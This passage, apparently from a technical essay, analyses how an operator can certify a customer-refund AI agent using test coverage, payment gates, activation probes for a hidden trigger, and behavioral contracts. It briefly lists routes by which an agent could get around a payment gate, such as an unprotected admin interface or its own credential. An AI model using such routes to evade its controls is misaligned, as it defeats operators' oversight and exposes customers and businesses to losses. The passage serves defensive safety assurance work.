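Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Predictions become tighter with records from several environments and looser under weaker assumptions. For the medical system, the guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it would have to be positive to rule out treatment 0. It falls to −0.55 if the system's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.1.

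Bellot and colleagues also derive limits for the harm that the agent's model attributes to a decision, meaning the probability that the decision turns out badly and a default decision would have turned out well. Their printed formula can't be right, because it gives a harm of at least 1 when both decisions always succeed. The standard inequality for joint probabilities gives sensible limits. If the refund agent resolves 95% of complaints and a human employee would resolve 97%, then between 2% and 5% of all complaints are ones that the agent fails to resolve but the employee would have resolved. Success rates alone can't narrow this range.

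Language-model agents may not maximize anything so consistently, and if they don't, their past behavior supports even weaker predictions. A more modest goal is to certify particular steps. *World Models in Pieces* shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment, but that carefully designed tasks can verify whether an agent accurately models specific transitions. The shop could focus such tests on the step from checking a customer's identity to making the payment.

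### Assumptions that support stronger claims

Liu accepts that tests and logs still help with debugging and with estimating risk on a stated distribution. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a passed test suite as evidence of compliance within the tested domain. To extend a claim to deployment, Liu requires "bridge assumptions" that link the evaluated situations to the deployed ones. These include wider test coverage, structural restrictions on the agent and trusted evidence other than behavior.

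Wider coverage can greatly reduce the number of sessions needed if the operator knows where failures are likely. Suppose a customer asks to change the card for a refund in one session in 1,000. The shop could simulate 3,000 such requests, and if none leads to a failure, at most 0.1% of card changes fail, with 95% confidence. These failures then affect at most one session in a million. Establishing the same bound from ordinary sessions would take three million of them. The shop has to assume that the simulated requests resemble real ones, and it learns nothing about failures that don't involve a card change.

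Realistic simulations make that assumption more plausible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a candidate model on realistic conversation contexts. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explains that ordinary evaluations often use handcrafted or adversarial prompts, so they are a distorted sample of real use.

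An operator may also want to use old logs to show that a new version of the agent is better. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) proves that this takes at least ln(1/δ)/K* episodes on average, where δ is the allowed chance of a false certificate. K* measures how clearly the logs distinguish the true environment from the most similar one in which the new version is no improvement. With δ = 0.05 and K* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 episodes. If the improvement depends on situations that never appear in the logs, K* can be zero, in which case no amount of logged data is enough.

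Structural limits restrict what the agent can do whether or not anyone can predict its behavior. If a payment service refuses refunds above 500 dollars without human approval, that limit applies to every refund, including those requested in Portuguese. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyzes which rules a software gate can enforce at the moment of action. These rules include caps, quotas and rate limits, for which the gate keeps a running count per customer or account. If the agent has complied so far, blocking an action never breaks such a rule, so the gate can safely block when in doubt.

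A quota can also limit total losses. If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day averaging 40 dollars, it pays out about 40,000 dollars daily, with a standard deviation of roughly 1,300 dollars under the exponential distribution used earlier. A daily limit of 45,000 dollars would almost never affect normal business, and it would cap the day's losses even if every refund were fraudulent.

This guarantee holds only if every route to a payment passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists ways an agent could get around a correct gate, such as an unprotected administrator interface, another tool or a credential of its own. The operator can't rule these out from the gate's specification and has to examine the deployed system.

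Trusted evidence of another kind could come from the model's internals. In Srivastava's analysis, a probe reads the model's parameters or activations and classifies whether the trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time in both directions, it flags 10% of sessions even when the trigger never occurs. A probe that flags 14% of sessions therefore implies that the trigger is present in

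(0.14 − 0.10)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 5%

of them. By Srivastava's method, it takes about 29,000 deployed sessions to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That is useful for a trigger that is common in deployment, but a trigger in one session in 10,000 would be lost in the error. The operator also has to know the probe's accuracy, which is difficult without examples of the trigger.

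Srivastava also gives a formula for the average loss when the trigger is present, but its proof contains a mistake. If a trigger is present in 10% of sessions and always causes a loss of 1, with no loss otherwise, the formula gives about 0.56 instead of 1. Operators should not use the paper's sample size for estimating the overall risk, because it relies on that formula.

Mathematical proofs about an agent's program would be another source of evidence, but they have limits too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) observes that a finite record can confirm that a program opened a safe, but not that it never will. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any certification method that never approves a dangerous agent must fail to approve some safe one, whose operator then loses the use of it. This result doesn't rule out proving that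 a particular agent is safe.

### Written limits in practice

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a system of written limits for agents. A contract lists conditions that must hold at the start, hard limits that the agent must never break, soft limits that it may break briefly, and actions for recovering from a soft violation. An agent satisfies the contract if it has at least probability p of breaking no hard limit during a session, and at least probability p of recovering from every significant soft violation within k steps.

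Recovery matters most in long sessions. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps, it completes the session without a violation only 37% of the time. If recovery succeeds for 95% of violations, the session ends with no unrepaired violation at least 95% of the time. Recovery can help with an impolite sentence but not with a payment to the wrong person. By default, the software only reports violations, so the operator has to add the corrections.

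In the main experiment, seven models each gave financial advice in 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. On average, they satisfied 97.3% of hard limits with a contract and 96.1% without, and the difference was not statistically significant for five of the models. These percentages are not the probability p. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 94.6% of hard limits with a contract but still averaged 1.93 hard violations per session.

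GPT-5.2 broke no hard limit in its 30 sessions under contract, but so few sessions establish little. By the exact version of the rule of three, they support p ≥ 0.905 with 95% confidence. Even that holds only if the sessions were independent draws from the population of interest, but they were three runs of each of ten tasks. Bhardwaj recommends p ≥ 0.99 for safety-critical uses, and supporting that with the same confidence would take 299 sessions without a violation.

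In Bhardwaj's most prominent result, the software found 6.15 soft violations per session with a contract and 0.10 without. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, the 0.10 figure comes from replaying the recorded sessions through the same evaluator afterwards, which should have found the violations if they had been there all along. Perhaps the contract text in the prompt changed the agents' behavior, or the two evaluations weren't equivalent.

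A contract, like an envelope, covers only what its author chose to measure. Bhardwaj warns that a few shallow limits can produce high compliance scores and a false sense of security.

The first paper also multiplies the reliabilities of several agents, assuming that their failures are independent given a correct handoff. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

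This matters if the shop wants a second agent to check each refund. Suppose each agent is wrong in 1% of sessions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one session in 10,000. With a 90% overlap, both are wrong in about one session in 106, so the second agent adds almost no protection.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that every agent in a chain succeeds, without assuming that their successes are independent. If only the separate success rates are known, the bound can be useless. For example, it is zero for four agents that each succeed 75% of the time. Measuring how often agents succeed together improves the bound, and in one four-stage experiment additional joint measurements raised it from 25% to 41%.

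### Which claims have support

The table sorts claims the shop might make about its agent. "Envelope alone" means a calibrated envelope and the sampling conditions written into the certificate.

| Claim | Support | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of normal sessions from the October population fall inside, with 95% confidence | Envelope alone | None beyond the certificate's own conditions |
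| Coverage is still at least 99% in December, with 95% confidence | With a named assumption | The distribution of normal sessions has not changed |
| At most 0.1% of sessions inside are harmful, with 95% confidence | With a named assumption | Reviewers found no harm in 3,000 random sessions from inside and would have recognized it |
| Failures after a card change affect at most one session in a million, with 95% confidence | With a named assumption | 3,000 simulated card changes without a failure resemble real ones, which occur in one session in 1,000 |
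| No refund above 500 dollars goes out without approval | With a named assumption | Every route to a payment passes through the gate |
| The agent will not make a particular decision under a known new condition | With a named assumption | The agent maximizes utility with an accurate causal model, and the record satisfies Bellot and colleagues' inequality |
| A session inside the envelope is safe | Not supported | |
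| A session outside the envelope is harmful | Not supported | |
| The agent is safe in situations missing from the record | Not supported | |
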